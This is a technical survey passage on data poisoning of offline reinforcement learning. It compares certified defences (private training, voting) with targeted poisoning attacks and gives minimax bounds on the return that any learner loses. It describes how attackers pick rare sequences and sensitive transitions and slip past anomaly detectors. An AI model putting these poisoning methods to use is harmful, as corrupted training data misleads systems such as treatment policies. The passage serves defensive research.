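The 500 episodes from 50 policies are as informative about the average return as somewhere between 50 and 500 independent samples, depending on how much of the variance in return comes from training and how much from the episodes. By a standard rule for grouped samples, the equivalent number is 263 if training accounts for a tenth of the variance and 91 if it accounts for half. These figures describe the typical error of the average and don't restore a 99.9% guarantee. With this method, playing more episodes with the same 50 policies wouldn't bring the guaranteed margin below $0.28b$, but training 500 policies and playing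 one episode with each would reduce it to $0.087b$.

### One policy from an average over many

The certificate applies to the average return over training runs, but a hospital would normally deploy a policy from a single run. Suppose each run produces a policy that earns either 100 or nothing, and 87% of clean runs produce one that earns 100. If poisoning reduces that share to 78.5%, the expected return is 78.5, which just meets the shortfall bound. A hospital that trains once then has a 21.5% chance of deploying a policy that earns nothing.

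The attacker can't choose which hospital gets the bad run, because the attacker doesn't know the noise. Privacy also limits the probability of a bad run directly. For any return $c$ that a developer considers the minimum acceptable,

$$\Pr[C(\tilde\pi)<c]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[C(\pi)<c]+\delta.$$

If 1% of clean runs produce a policy below the minimum, at most 1.7% of poisoned runs do at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.001$. This bound is more useful than a bound on the average for someone who will train only once, but establishing it takes many training runs. If 50 clean policies all pass, the developer can say with 99.9% confidence only that fewer than 13% of clean runs fail, which allows up to 21% of poisoned runs to fail. Showing with the same confidence that at most 1% of clean runs fail would take 688 runs without a failure.

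The per-state certificates in the same work apply to yet another policy, which takes the action with the highest score in each state. Liu and colleagues define an action's score as the probability that a training run produces a policy that prefers it, and they estimate the scores by letting the 50 policies vote. The chosen action is certified if its lowest possible score under poisoning exceeds the highest possible score of every other action. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.001$, for example, poisoning could lower the chosen action's score from 90% to 33% and raise another action's score from 10% to 27%, so the choice is certified.

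The return theorem applies to the average of the returns that policies earn individually, and a vote among them may do much worse. Suppose five policies each drive a car home safely. Two take route A, and the other three each take a different route. The vote sends the car down route A, since every other route gets only one vote. There, the three policies that never learned to drive route A outvote the two that did, and the car goes off the road, even though each policy has a perfect return on its own.

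A developer could apply the return theorem to the vote by treating all 50 training runs as one procedure. But each run would add to the privacy loss. Under the simplest accounting, $\varepsilon$ would be 50 times as large and the bound would be practically zero. A developer currently can't get both certificates for one system, and has to choose between deploying the vote with certified actions and deploying a randomly trained policy with a certified average return.

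### Tighter certificates from supervised learning

In 2026, three papers on supervised learning proposed certificates tighter or more general than those derived from a single pair of privacy parameters. None appears to apply its method to return, but parts of the mathematics might carry over.

A training procedure satisfies differential privacy for many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at once, and its *privacy profile* lists the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives a formula that converts this profile into the lowest probability an outcome can have after poisoning. Return divided by $b$ lies between 0 and 1, so the formula also applies to its average. The result is the higher of the return bound and the shortfall bound, taken at the point on the profile that makes it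 highest.

The gain can be large. Suppose the worst attack has the same effect on training as shifting a Gaussian distribution by half its standard deviation. The next table gives the bounds for a clean return of 87 out of 100. The rows differ only in how they describe the privacy of the same training.

| Description of the privacy guarantee | Bound from the return | Bound from the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
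| One pair, with $\delta$ fixed at 0.001 | 22.5 | 49.6 |
| Rényi, at the best order | 59.0 | 68.5 |
| Best pair on the whole profile | 67.3 | 73.4 |

The highest bound that can follow from this property alone is 73.4. It equals $b\,\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(J/b)-0.5)$, the same form as Kumar and colleagues' bound for altered observations. The pair that achieves it has $\varepsilon\approx0.44$ and $\delta\approx0.064$. A $\delta$ this large would be unacceptable for protecting patients' privacy, but against poisoning it lowers the bound on return by only 6.4 points.

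The paper also counts changed records more precisely. The corrected Rényi formula treats a batch that contains any of the $r$ changed records as if it contained all of them. With 50 changed records and a sampling probability of one in a thousand, about 4.9% of batches contain at least one changed record, but only 0.12% contain two or more. The new method uses the actual probability of each number of changed records in a batch. The paper proves that, for added and removed records, no certificate based only on the clipping, sampling and noise can be tighter.

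Another result in the paper gives a simple return certificate for a log split into $u$ partitions. It treats picking one partition at random as a private procedure, with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=r/u$ when an attack touches $r$ partitions. Suppose a developer trains one subpolicy per partition and picks one at random for each episode, instead of combining their votes. An attack on $r$ partitions can then lower the expected return by at most $br/u$. If 50 subpolicies average 87 out of 100, inserting five trajectories can't bring the average below 77. The certificate requires no added noise or tree search, and it holds in random environments. But each subpolicy learns from a fiftieth of the log, so the clean return may be much lower than with a policy trained on the whole log.

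Differential privacy allows for any change to a record, which is too pessimistic when attackers make only small changes, as Zhou and colleagues' do. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the size of each alteration and the change to the input at test time. The framework trains models on random samples of the data with noise added to the examples, and measures the attack's effect with f-divergences, a broad family of distances between probability distributions. Its certificates show that the average of a bounded quantity can't become negative. The return minus a promised minimum is such a quantity, so the framework might extend to return, but the paper develops it for classifiers and covers only replaced examples, not inserted or deleted ones.

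*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* certifies a single training run instead of an average over runs. It fixes the random seed and the order of the data, then writes the attack, every training step and the final evaluation as one optimisation problem. The solution gives the worst possible attack and the exact damage it does to that run. A certificate of this kind for return would apply to the policy a hospital actually deploys. So far, the method has produced exact certificates only for small linear models, and for return the optimisation problem would also have to include the environment.

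## What the privacy-based bound has certified, and what attacks do in practice

Liu and colleagues tested private training on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running. HalfCheetah's actions are continuous, so COPA's voting and tree search don't work on it. Each log held 2 million transitions, divided into 976 trajectories for Freeway, 3,648 for Breakout and 2,000 for HalfCheetah. They trained the Atari policies with DQN or C51 and the HalfCheetah policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the log.

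### What the noise costs

The table gives the average return in a clean environment after training on clean data. The noise levels $\sigma$ were 1, 2 and 3 for Freeway and HalfCheetah, and 1, 1.5 and 2 for Breakout.

| | No noise | Lowest noise | Middle noise | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 |
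| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 |
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

In HalfCheetah, the noise reduced the return by 6% to 14%. In Freeway, the lowest noise level caused nearly all of the loss, and tripling the noise lowered DQN's return by less than one further point. Breakout was much more sensitive to noise. With C51 and the highest noise, the policy kept only 26% of its ordinary return even without poisoned data, and a certified lower bound can't exceed that clean return.

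Protecting transitions and protecting trajectories require different training procedures, but Liu and colleagues report only one clean return for each noise level. A reader can't tell whether the two kinds of protection reduce clean return by the same amount.

### Thresholds for single actions

More noise also raised the per-state thresholds. For DQN in Freeway, the average threshold rose from 32.6 trajectories at the lowest noise level to 102.4 at the highest, while return fell by 0.9 points. In Breakout, the threshold rose from 3.2 to 16.9, and return fell by 98 points.

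For a fair comparison with COPA, Liu and colleagues reran simple voting with 50 partitions on their own logs and chose the noise level at which the two methods earned about the same clean return. These are the results for DQN, with thresholds in trajectories:

| | Freeway, private training | Freeway, COPA | Breakout, private training | Breakout, COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 16.6 | 16.4 | 320.8 | 325.7 |
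| Average threshold | 58.7 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Largest threshold | 66 | 13 | 99 | 25 |

The conference slides summarise the result as certified radii about five times larger than in earlier work. That is true of the largest thresholds in both games and of the average in Freeway, but the average threshold in Breakout was only 15% higher than COPA's. Since the Breakout average was 7.6, at most 8% of the steps in that game can have had a threshold of 99.

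A few very high thresholds would still be valuable if they fell in the states where mistakes do the most harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that they do, because the policies agree most strongly where one action is clearly best, which is typically at critical moments. Wu and colleagues assumed the opposite when they designed their rules for pooling votes: that subpolicies disagree most in the states where a wrong action does the most harm. Neither group reports thresholds alongside the harm from a wrong action, so the question is open.

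Some of the largest thresholds may be artefacts of the search procedure, which looks for each threshold within a preset range. With C51 in Breakout, the maximum was exactly 100 at both of the lower noise levels, for both transitions and trajectories. Such a round, repeated number looks like the end of the range, in which case the true maximum is higher. COPA's maximum of 25 in Breakout is a real limit, because 50 subpolicies can never certify more than that.

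The results also depend heavily on the privacy accounting. At noise level 2, the average Breakout threshold for DQN was 16.9 trajectories with Rényi differential privacy and 0.08 with approximate differential privacy. In Freeway, the thresholds were 58.7 and 0.7. The choice of accounting changes the proof but not the training, so the low thresholds are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could change the policy's actions.

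### How the certified return falls

Liu and colleagues plot the lower bound on expected return against the poisoning size for each game and noise level. DQN kept higher bounds than C51, and Rényi accounting gave higher bounds than approximate accounting in every setting.

The paper gives exact values for HalfCheetah at noise level 2, where the clean return was 87.0. With 200 of the 2,000 trajectories (10%) poisoned, the certified return was 48.8, which allows for a loss of 44%. With 400 (20%) poisoned, it was 23.2, which allows for a loss of 73%.

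For the same certified return, the policies could tolerate about ten times as many poisoned transitions as poisoned trajectories. But each HalfCheetah trajectory contains 1,000 transitions, so the tolerated transition edits cover a much smaller share of the data. An attacker who rewrites 200 trajectories controls 200,000 transitions, or 10% of the log. If the attacker instead edits individual transitions in the database afterwards, the same return is certified for only about 2,000 changed transitions, or 0.1%.

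Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the second attacker's ability to pick out the transitions that matter most. This can't be the whole explanation, because their definition also lets an attacker who poisons trajectories choose exactly what to write in every step. The training procedures also differ. A given HalfCheetah trajectory is used in about one training step in 63, far more often than any single transition, so it has more chances to influence the policy.

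The tenfold difference doesn't hold for single actions. In Breakout at noise level 1.5, the average per-state threshold was 7.9 transitions or 7.6 trajectories, even though an average Breakout trajectory contains about 550 transitions. The paper doesn't explain why the two thresholds are so close.

### 7.17% against 0.008%

The best-known result of this work compares its return certificates with COPA's. In Freeway, Liu and colleagues could guarantee at least half the return with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, about 900 times COPA's 0.008%. In Breakout, they could guarantee it with 2.05% poisoned, about 270 times COPA's 0.0075%.

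The percentages refer to logs of very different sizes. COPA's must refer to the much larger logs that Wu and colleagues used, because 0.008% of Liu and colleagues' 976 Freeway trajectories would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. Multiplying each percentage by the size of its log gives the approximate number of trajectories:

| | Trajectories in the log | Share poisoned | Trajectories poisoned |
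|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, private training | 976 | 7.17% | 70 |
| Freeway, COPA | 121,892 | 0.008% | 10 |
| Breakout, private training | 3,648 | 2.05% | 75 |
| Breakout, COPA | 209,049 | 0.0075% | 16 |

Measured in trajectories, private training's advantage over COPA is a factor of seven in Freeway and just under five in Breakout. The advantage may be twice as large against an attacker who rewrites trajectories, because COPA counts a rewritten trajectory as two changes and private training counts it as one.

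It isn't obvious whether counts or percentages make the fairer comparison. COPA's ceiling depends only on the number of partitions, so with 50 partitions it becomes a smaller percentage of the log as the log grows. In private training, if the batch size and the number of training steps stay fixed, each trajectory in a larger log enters fewer batches, so the number of poisoned trajectories it can tolerate should grow roughly in proportion to the log. Private training would then have an advantage on large logs that the counts in the table understate. But a developer with 121,892 trajectories could also run COPA with many more than 50 partitions. A proper test would run both methods on the same log, each with its best settings, and Liu and colleagues ran such a test only for single actions.

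The two methods also certify different quantities. COPA bounds the return of one voting policy over a shortened episode, whereas private training bounds the average return over training runs and full episodes. COPA's clean return in its shortened Breakout episode was 2, so a guarantee of half that return is only one point. Half the return of a DQN policy trained privately for Breakout would be between 134 and 183 points, depending on the noise.

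"Half the return" also needs a baseline. If the baseline is what the private policy earns on clean data, the noise has already lowered it. For DQN in Freeway at the highest noise level, the private policy earns 16.0 on clean data. Half of that is 8.0, which is 40% of the 20.1 that ordinary training earns.

The paper's abstract presents the result as a guarantee with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, but this holds only if the poisoned data are confined to 7% of the trajectories. If the tenfold rule applies, the matching budget for single transitions in Freeway would be about 700 out of 2 million, or 0.035%.

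### Return under attack

Liu and colleagues tested policies in practice by poisoning the HalfCheetah log in two ways and training on it with noise level 2. One attack replaced the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers. The other reversed the sign of the rewards, so that the log recorded good running as bad. They ran each attack 150 times.

| Trajectories poisoned | Average return, random rewards | Average return, reversed rewards | Certified lower bound |
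|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 87.0 | – |
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

Even the worst single run, at 56.4, stayed well above the bound. Reversing the rewards did more damage than randomising them, but caused only 48% of the loss the certificate allows at 10% poisoning and 41% at 20%.

The return under the worst possible attack lies between the values in the last two columns. This range is 48.8 to 68.5 at 10% poisoning and 23.2 to 61.0 at 20%, so its width nearly doubles. A better attack would lower the upper end, and a better proof would raise the lower end. The experiment can't show which end is closer to the true worst case.

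The bound is probably loose. It has to hold for every training procedure with the same privacy guarantee, including one in which a few changed records shift probability from the best policies to the worst as efficiently as the guarantee permits. A real attacker can only influence the policy through clipped updates to a neural network, and may have no data that would shift probability that efficiently. Part of the gap also comes from estimating the clean return from 500 episodes. If the maximum return was set at 100, the allowance for estimation error subtracts up to 8.7 points before the privacy loss is counted. Bounding the shortfall instead of the return might close some of the remaining gap.

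The attacks were also weak. They changed only the rewards, although the certificate allows an attacker to invent whole trajectories. They followed a fixed rule that was not designed to exploit the training procedure. *CS-GBA* notes that cautious offline algorithms can filter out naive poisoning because they rely less on data that look unlike the rest of the log. It adds that transitions contribute unevenly to learning, so an attacker who picks them at random wastes much of the budget.

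The experiment also doesn't show that the noise protected the policy, because Liu and colleagues don't report the same attacks on IQL without noise. IQL without noise might have resisted the attacks just as well.

### Attacks that choose their targets

Two attacks published in 2025 did far more damage to ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues target rare sequences of behaviour and disguise them as common ones. To measure how well the log covers what a policy will do, they divide how often the policy meets each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the log, and call the largest such ratio $C$. The usual upper bound on the error in a policy's estimated values grows in proportion to $C$. For a sequence of $\ell$ steps, the ratio can be as large as $C^{\ell}$, so if $C$ is 2, a five-step sequence can raise the factor from 2 to 32.

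The bound gives the largest possible error, and the actual error may be smaller. The experiments suggest that sequences matter less than the formula implies. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, altering five consecutive steps in each chosen sequence cut the return by 85%, and altering five separate steps cut it by 83%, so most of the drop seems to come from the choice of targets.

With 1% of the data altered, the average loss of return across three robots and a driving simulator was 83%. It rose to 90% when the attacker first trained a policy on clean data and used what the policy had learned to group similar situations. On HalfCheetah, the average return over four algorithms fell from 4,456 to 641. These returns are on a different scale from Liu and colleagues', so only the percentages are comparable. The driving policies lost less, 68% on average. Behaviour cloning, one of the four algorithms,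 lost 87% of its return on HalfCheetah. An attack on rewards alone could not have caused this loss, because behaviour cloning copies the actions in the log and ignores rewards.

A standard anomaly detector performed poorly on the altered data, with an F1 score of 12.5%, compared with more than 87% on other datasets. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned points the detector finds.

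The second attack limits the total perturbation across the log instead of the perturbation on each transition. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* allocates this shared budget to the transitions whose recorded outcome differs most from the learner's prediction, where training is most sensitive. The table shows average returns on Walker2D over five training runs, in the setting that did the most damage.

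| Algorithm | Clean data | Random noise | Targeted, same limit on each transition | Targeted, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Most of the damage came from choosing the targets and the direction of the changes. Sharing the budget added to it in 27 of the 28 settings tested. In the other, which used CQL, the older method did slightly better. The introduction describes results on three simulated robots and an attack that is harder to detect than earlier ones, but the paper gives figures only for Walker2D and none for detection.

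A few large changes did more harm than many small ones. The share of data altered multiplied by the size of each change appears to be almost constant across the settings. Altering ten times as many transitions by a tenth as much reduced CQL's loss of return from 82% to 28%. This gives some support to certificates that count changed records and ignore the size of each change.

Of the four algorithms in the table, IQL earned the lowest return on clean data but the highest under attack. It lost at most 33% of its return, while the other three lost 82% to 85%. The HalfCheetah results for private training also used IQL, and there reversing the rewards lowered return by 21% and 30%. Some of that resilience probably comes from IQL rather than from the noise added in private training.

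A policy can also plan with a model of its environment learned from the log. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) warns that small changes to such a model can propagate over the planning horizon and mislead the policy. The theorem on expected return would still apply if the model were trained privately and planning didn't use the log again, because planning would then count as post-processing. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a system.

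### Whether a certificate would cover these attacks

Neither of the 2025 attacks has been tried on certified training. Zhou and colleagues tested five ordinary algorithms and described defences against poisoned sequences in offline learning as largely unexplored. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* mentions certified defences but tests its attack on four ordinary algorithms. One can still work out whether attacks of this size would fall within the certified sets.

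In the HalfCheetah log of Liu and colleagues, 1% of the data is 20,000 transitions. If an attacker alters that many as 4,000 five-step sequences, scattered at random over the 2,000 trajectories, about 86% of the trajectories will contain at least one altered sequence. The certified return had already fallen to 23.2 with 20% of trajectories poisoned, so the trajectory certificate would guarantee almost nothing. The transition certificate would do no better, because by the tenfold rule its bound falls to about 23 at 4,000 altered transitions, a fifth of the number this attacker changes. In private training with batches of 32, about 27% of batches would contain altered data.

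The result is quite different if the attacker can reach only one part of the log. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker with access to just 1% of the data, in a block of consecutive time steps, and the attack still cut CQL's return on Walker2D by 70%. In the HalfCheetah log, such a block would touch no more than 21 trajectories, about 1% of the total. The certified return with 200 trajectories poisoned is 48.8, so it is at least that high with 21. Therefore, no attack confined to that block could cut the private policy's return, averaged over training runs, by more than 44%.

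The same number of altered transitions can therefore fall well inside the certificate or far outside it, depending on how many trajectories contain them. A hospital that pools records from 100 contributors of equal size could use a trajectory certificate against one dishonest contributor, who controls 1% of the patient stays, but not against someone with access to the combined database who changes one day in most of the stays.

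## How much return any learner must lose: minimax bounds

Voting and private training each limit what poisoning can do to one kind of learner. A cleverer training procedure might lose much less. A *minimax* bound covers every procedure at once, because it describes the loss of the best possible learner in the environment, and under the attack, that suit it worst. The loss here is the *suboptimality gap*, the expected return of the best possible policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the learned one:

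$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi).$$

No training procedure can escape a lower bound on this gap. An upper bound shows that at least one procedure does no worse.

### One rare action and two explanations

Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound for offline learning in 2021. Their attacker may replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the logged transitions and uses all of these replacements on the state-action pair that appears least often.

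An environment with $S=5$ states, $A=4$ actions, $H=10$ steps and a reward of 0 or 1 at each step has $SA=20$ state-action pairs. If the log holds 10,000 transitions, at least one pair has no more than 500 records, however the developer collected the data. An attacker who can rewrite a fraction $\epsilon$ = 1% of the log can change 100 records. If the pair has 500 records, changing 100 of its rewards from 0 to 1 raises its average reward by 0.2, or $SA\epsilon$ in general.

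Now suppose that an agent can stay in one state for all ten steps by repeating either of two actions. The common action earns 0.5 per step on average, and the attacker leaves its records alone. The rare action has 500 records, with an average reward of 0.6. As in Zhang's example with two drugs, that average has two possible explanations:

- The records are genuine. The rare action is the better one, and the best possible return is 6.
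- The rare action really earns 0.4, and the attacker changed 100 of its rewards. The common action is better, and the best possible return is 5.

The log is identical in both cases, so the learner has to make the same choice in both. Choosing the common action loses 1 if the records are genuine, and choosing the rare action loses 1 if they are not. In general, this loss is $SAH\epsilon/2$, which here is a tenth of the largest possible return. A bigger log wouldn't reduce the loss, because the attacker's budget grows with it.

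A learner can halve its worst-case loss by tossing a coin and sticking with the result, which loses 0.5 on average under either explanation. This is why the full proof has a 4 where the formula above has a 2. In that proof, the agent must also pass through a tree of states before it can collect any reward. This leaves at least seven of the ten steps in this example and lowers the guaranteed loss to 0.35. The printed proof uses the rarest pair, which may be a move the agent can make only once. Using the rarest pair whose action leaves the state unchanged repairs the argument and weakens the bound by at most another factor of two. Because rewards are random, the two logs don't always match, but they do with probability at least 1/4.

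Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for linear decision processes, where $d$ known features describe each state-action pair, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case with one feature per pair, so $d=SA$. The unavoidable gap is $\Omega(dH\epsilon)$, meaning at least some constant times $dH\epsilon$. This gap remains even if the learner chooses in advance how often each pair appears in the log. The attacker only has to alter rewards and can plan the attack without seeing individual records.

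### Why the number of pairs matters

The factor $d$ is surprising because the error in a well-known statistics problem, estimating a mean from poisoned data, has no such factor. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys methods for estimating the mean of a $d$-dimensional distribution when an attacker may replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples. For a Gaussian with identity covariance, every estimator must err by at least a constant times $\epsilon$. The argument again uses two indistinguishable cases, here two Gaussians with means about $\epsilon$ apart that can produce the same poisoned data. But some estimator achieves an error of order $\epsilon$ in any number of dimensions.

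High dimension makes that problem harder in other ways. Taking the median of each coordinate can give an error of order $\epsilon\sqrt d$, and the older methods that avoid this take time exponential in $d$. Faster methods appeared in 2016, but *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) points out that they assume on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ samples. With fewer, even the average of the clean samples errs by more than $\epsilon$. So a higher dimension requires more data but doesn't raise the error that remains with unlimited data.

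The difference arises because a sample of a vector carries information about all $d$ coordinates, whereas a logged transition carries information about the reward of only one state-action pair. A log is therefore a mixture of $SA$ separate estimation problems, and an attacker who concentrates on one of them raises the poisoned share of its data from $\epsilon$ to $SA\epsilon$. Once $d$ reaches $1/\epsilon$, robust learning is impossible in the worst case.

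Real problems can easily be that large. The loop diuretic model has 60 states and two actions, so it has 120 state-action pairs. Its 226,178 transitions average 1,885 per pair. An attacker who can replace 1% of the transitions, or 2,261, could therefore replace every record of at least one pair.

A learner that can experiment can remedy this by trying the rare action until it is no longer rare. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound on the loss in this online setting of $\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ (a horizon of about ten steps) and 1% of episodes corrupted, the learner must lose at least 0.05. The offline loss of 1 is larger by a factor of 20, the number of state-action pairs. However, nobody had found an algorithm that achieved the online bound without extra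 help, so the true online loss might have been higher.

A later result weakens the contrast. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who watches an online learner and interferes only when the learner picks the best action. With $d$ actions that all look equally poor, the learner has to try each one about $C/2$ times before the attacker's budget $C$ runs out. The expected loss over all of training is at least $(H-2)(d-1)C/64$, which again grows with the dimension $d$. This bound adds up losses during learning and doesn't measure the final policy, so it doesn't replace the earlier one.

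### Learning from a log that covers everything

Zhang and colleagues also designed a learner that comes close to their lower bound. It is a robust version of least-squares value iteration, which works backwards through an episode:

1. Divide the log at random into $H$ parts, one for each step of the episode.
2. For the last step, use regression to predict the reward from the features of each state-action pair. For earlier steps, predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
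3. Subtract a penalty for uncertainty, if the log covers some actions poorly.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when fitting the step before.

The regression must be robust, meaning that its error stays limited when a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records is false. The paper assumes such a method and builds on its guarantee, so a better regression method would immediately improve the paper's own guarantee.

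The learner needs no penalty under *uniform coverage*. In the tabular setting, this means that every state-action pair makes up at least a share $\xi$ of the clean log. With general features, it means that the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ has no eigenvalue below $\xi$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector of a logged pair, so the data vary in every direction. As the log grows, the gap falls to order $H^3\epsilon/\xi$ or less, if the reward noise is modest. The largest possible $\xi$ is $1/d$, which gives $H^3d\epsilon$. This matches the lower bound in $d$ and $\epsilon$ but is larger by a factor of $H^2$.

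Coverage is necessary because the attacker can concentrate the poisoning where data are scarce. If $\epsilon$ exceeds $\xi$, the attacker may be able to replace all the data in one direction, in which case no regression method can recover the true parameter in that direction.

### Pessimism, and why it needs a number

Few real logs cover everything, since doctors seldom try treatments they expect to do harm. A learner that takes every average at face value will be drawn to a rare action whose few records look excellent, and those are the cheapest records to forge. *Pessimistic* learners therefore subtract a penalty that is larger for rarer actions. In a table, the penalty that Zhang and colleagues propose is of order

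$$H\sqrt{\epsilon/\nu(s,a)},$$

where $\nu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the log.

In a one-step version of the earlier example, suppose the rare action makes up 5% of the log and the common one 50%. Ignoring constants, the penalties at $\epsilon=1\%$ are 0.45 for the rare action and 0.14 for the common one. They lower the rare action's score from 0.6 to 0.15 and the common action's from 0.5 to 0.36, so the learner picks the common action.

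The resulting guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that the log covers, which now means that a ratio $\kappa$ is finite. In the tabular case, $\kappa$ is the maximum, over all state-action pairs, of how often the comparison policy visits a pair divided by that pair's share of the log. With enough data, the learned policy's expected return is below the comparison policy's by at most the order of $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa\epsilon}$. This bound applies to the best covered policy, but not to a policy that relies on actions missing from the log.

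The square root makes this guarantee much weaker at low levels of poisoning. Reducing the poisoned share from 1% to 0.01% divides a bound proportional to $\epsilon$ by 100, but this one only by 10. The penalty may be the cause. In a simulation with three features, Zhang and colleagues compared their penalty with an older one, listed in a table as proportional to $\epsilon/\nu$. The older penalty was close to the largest error an attacker could cause when coverage was good, but far too large when coverage was poor. Theirs was looser under good coverage but did not grow excessively under poor coverage. They concluded that neither was tight.

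An attacker can also target coverage, as Zhou and colleagues do by disguising rare sequences as common ones. The theorems are stated in terms of coverage in the clean log, which the developer never sees. But replacing a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records changes any pair's share of the log by at most $\epsilon$, and the penalty formula corrects for this.

Both the penalty and the correction require the developer to know $\epsilon$, or a good upper limit on it, before training. No algorithm can avoid this requirement. Zhang and colleagues used the two-drug example to show that, without this knowledge, a learner that reliably succeeds on clean logs must fail badly on some poisoned ones, even when the log covers the best action well.

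A learner designed for a log in which 5% of the records may be false can avoid drug A, which makes up only 5% of that log, and choose drug B. If there was no attack, drug A was the better choice, but the learner's guarantee allows for this loss because $\kappa$ is 20 for always choosing drug A and only 1.05 for always choosing drug B.

Online learners can avoid this dilemma by testing their current policy. The algorithm in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* adapts to an unknown $\epsilon$. COPA's voting rules don't need to know $\epsilon$ either. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they can certify against only a fixed maximum number of poisoned trajectories, which becomes a vanishing fraction of the dataset as it grows.

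### Measuring the size of an attack

A count of altered records treats a tiny change and a complete forgery alike. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure an attack by how much it distorts what the learner is trying to estimate. For any function $g$ that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each state, let $(\mathcal{T}^h g)(s,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, plus the expected value of the next state. Let $\mathcal{T}_i^h$ be the same quantity under the attacker's interference in trajectory $i$. The *cumulative corruption* $\zeta$ is a limit on the total distortion over $n$ trajectories:

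$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|(\mathcal{T}^h g^{h+1}-\mathcal{T}_i^h g^{h+1})(s_i^h,a_i^h)\big|\le\zeta.$$

The attacker acts during data collection, as in Liu and colleagues' trajectory-level poisoning. Only the direct interference counts towards $\zeta$, because its later effects still follow the environment's true rules.

Total reward in an episode is at most 1 here. For linear decision processes with good coverage, corruption adds a term of order $d\zeta/n$ to the gap. With $d = 20$ features, $n = 10{,}000$ trajectories and a total corruption of $\zeta = 100$, this term is 0.2, ignoring constants. Zhang's bound for partial coverage, converted to the same units, is of order $d\sqrt{\zeta/n}$, which is 2 for the same values, twice the largest possible return.

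The improvement comes from weighting the records. In ordinary regression, an attacker can do the most damage through unusual records, because few similar records offset their effect. Ye and colleagues give a record less weight when its prediction is more uncertain. The uncertainty depends on the weights, so they start with equal weights and recompute them until the weights converge.

The method also works when the value function isn't linear, for example when it comes from a neural network. The class of functions must contain the true value function and the result of applying $\mathcal{T}^h$ to any function in the class. The corruption term is of order $\zeta/(n\,c)$, where $c$ measures how well the functions in the class can be told apart from the log. In the linear case with good coverage, $c$ is proportional to $1/d$. A tree of states like Zhang's gives a lower bound of the same order,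 $\Omega(\zeta/(n\,c))$, even for a learner that knows $\zeta$. The best achievable dependence on the attack in this setting is therefore known up to constants and logarithms.

Ye and colleagues added weights to an existing offline method and tested it on three simulated robots, corrupting either rewards or transitions, at random or adversarially. The weights raised the average return over 12 settings from 1,084 to 2,213. Two other standard methods averaged 630 and 607, although both did about as well as the weighted method on HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted rewards. Ye and colleagues tuned the strength of the weighting instead of deriving it from a known $\zeta$, so the theorem doesn't certify these returns.

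The 2024 work by Ye, He and colleagues extends the idea to learners that first estimate the environment's transition probabilities and then plan. Their learner keeps every model that fits the weighted data well enough and picks the policy with the highest return under the least favourable of these models. At each step of the episode, $C$ limits the sum of the attack's largest relative changes to transition probabilities. Over $T$ trajectories with coverage $c$, corruption adds a term of order $HC/(Tc)$ to the upper bound on lost return, while the lower bound is of order $C/(Tc)$. The theory assumes the rewards are known and the attacker can't cause transitions that would otherwise be impossible.

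### More features than trajectories

Bounds that grow with $d$ give no useful guarantee when a log has more features than trajectories, as is common with neural networks. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only $s$ of the $d$ features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner need not know which. For logs that cover the best policy, the corruption term in its bound is of order $H^3\sqrt{s\kappa\epsilon}$, while the comparable earlier result has $d$ in place of $s$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, this term is ten times smaller. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the hard case for that bound is a table in which every feature matters.

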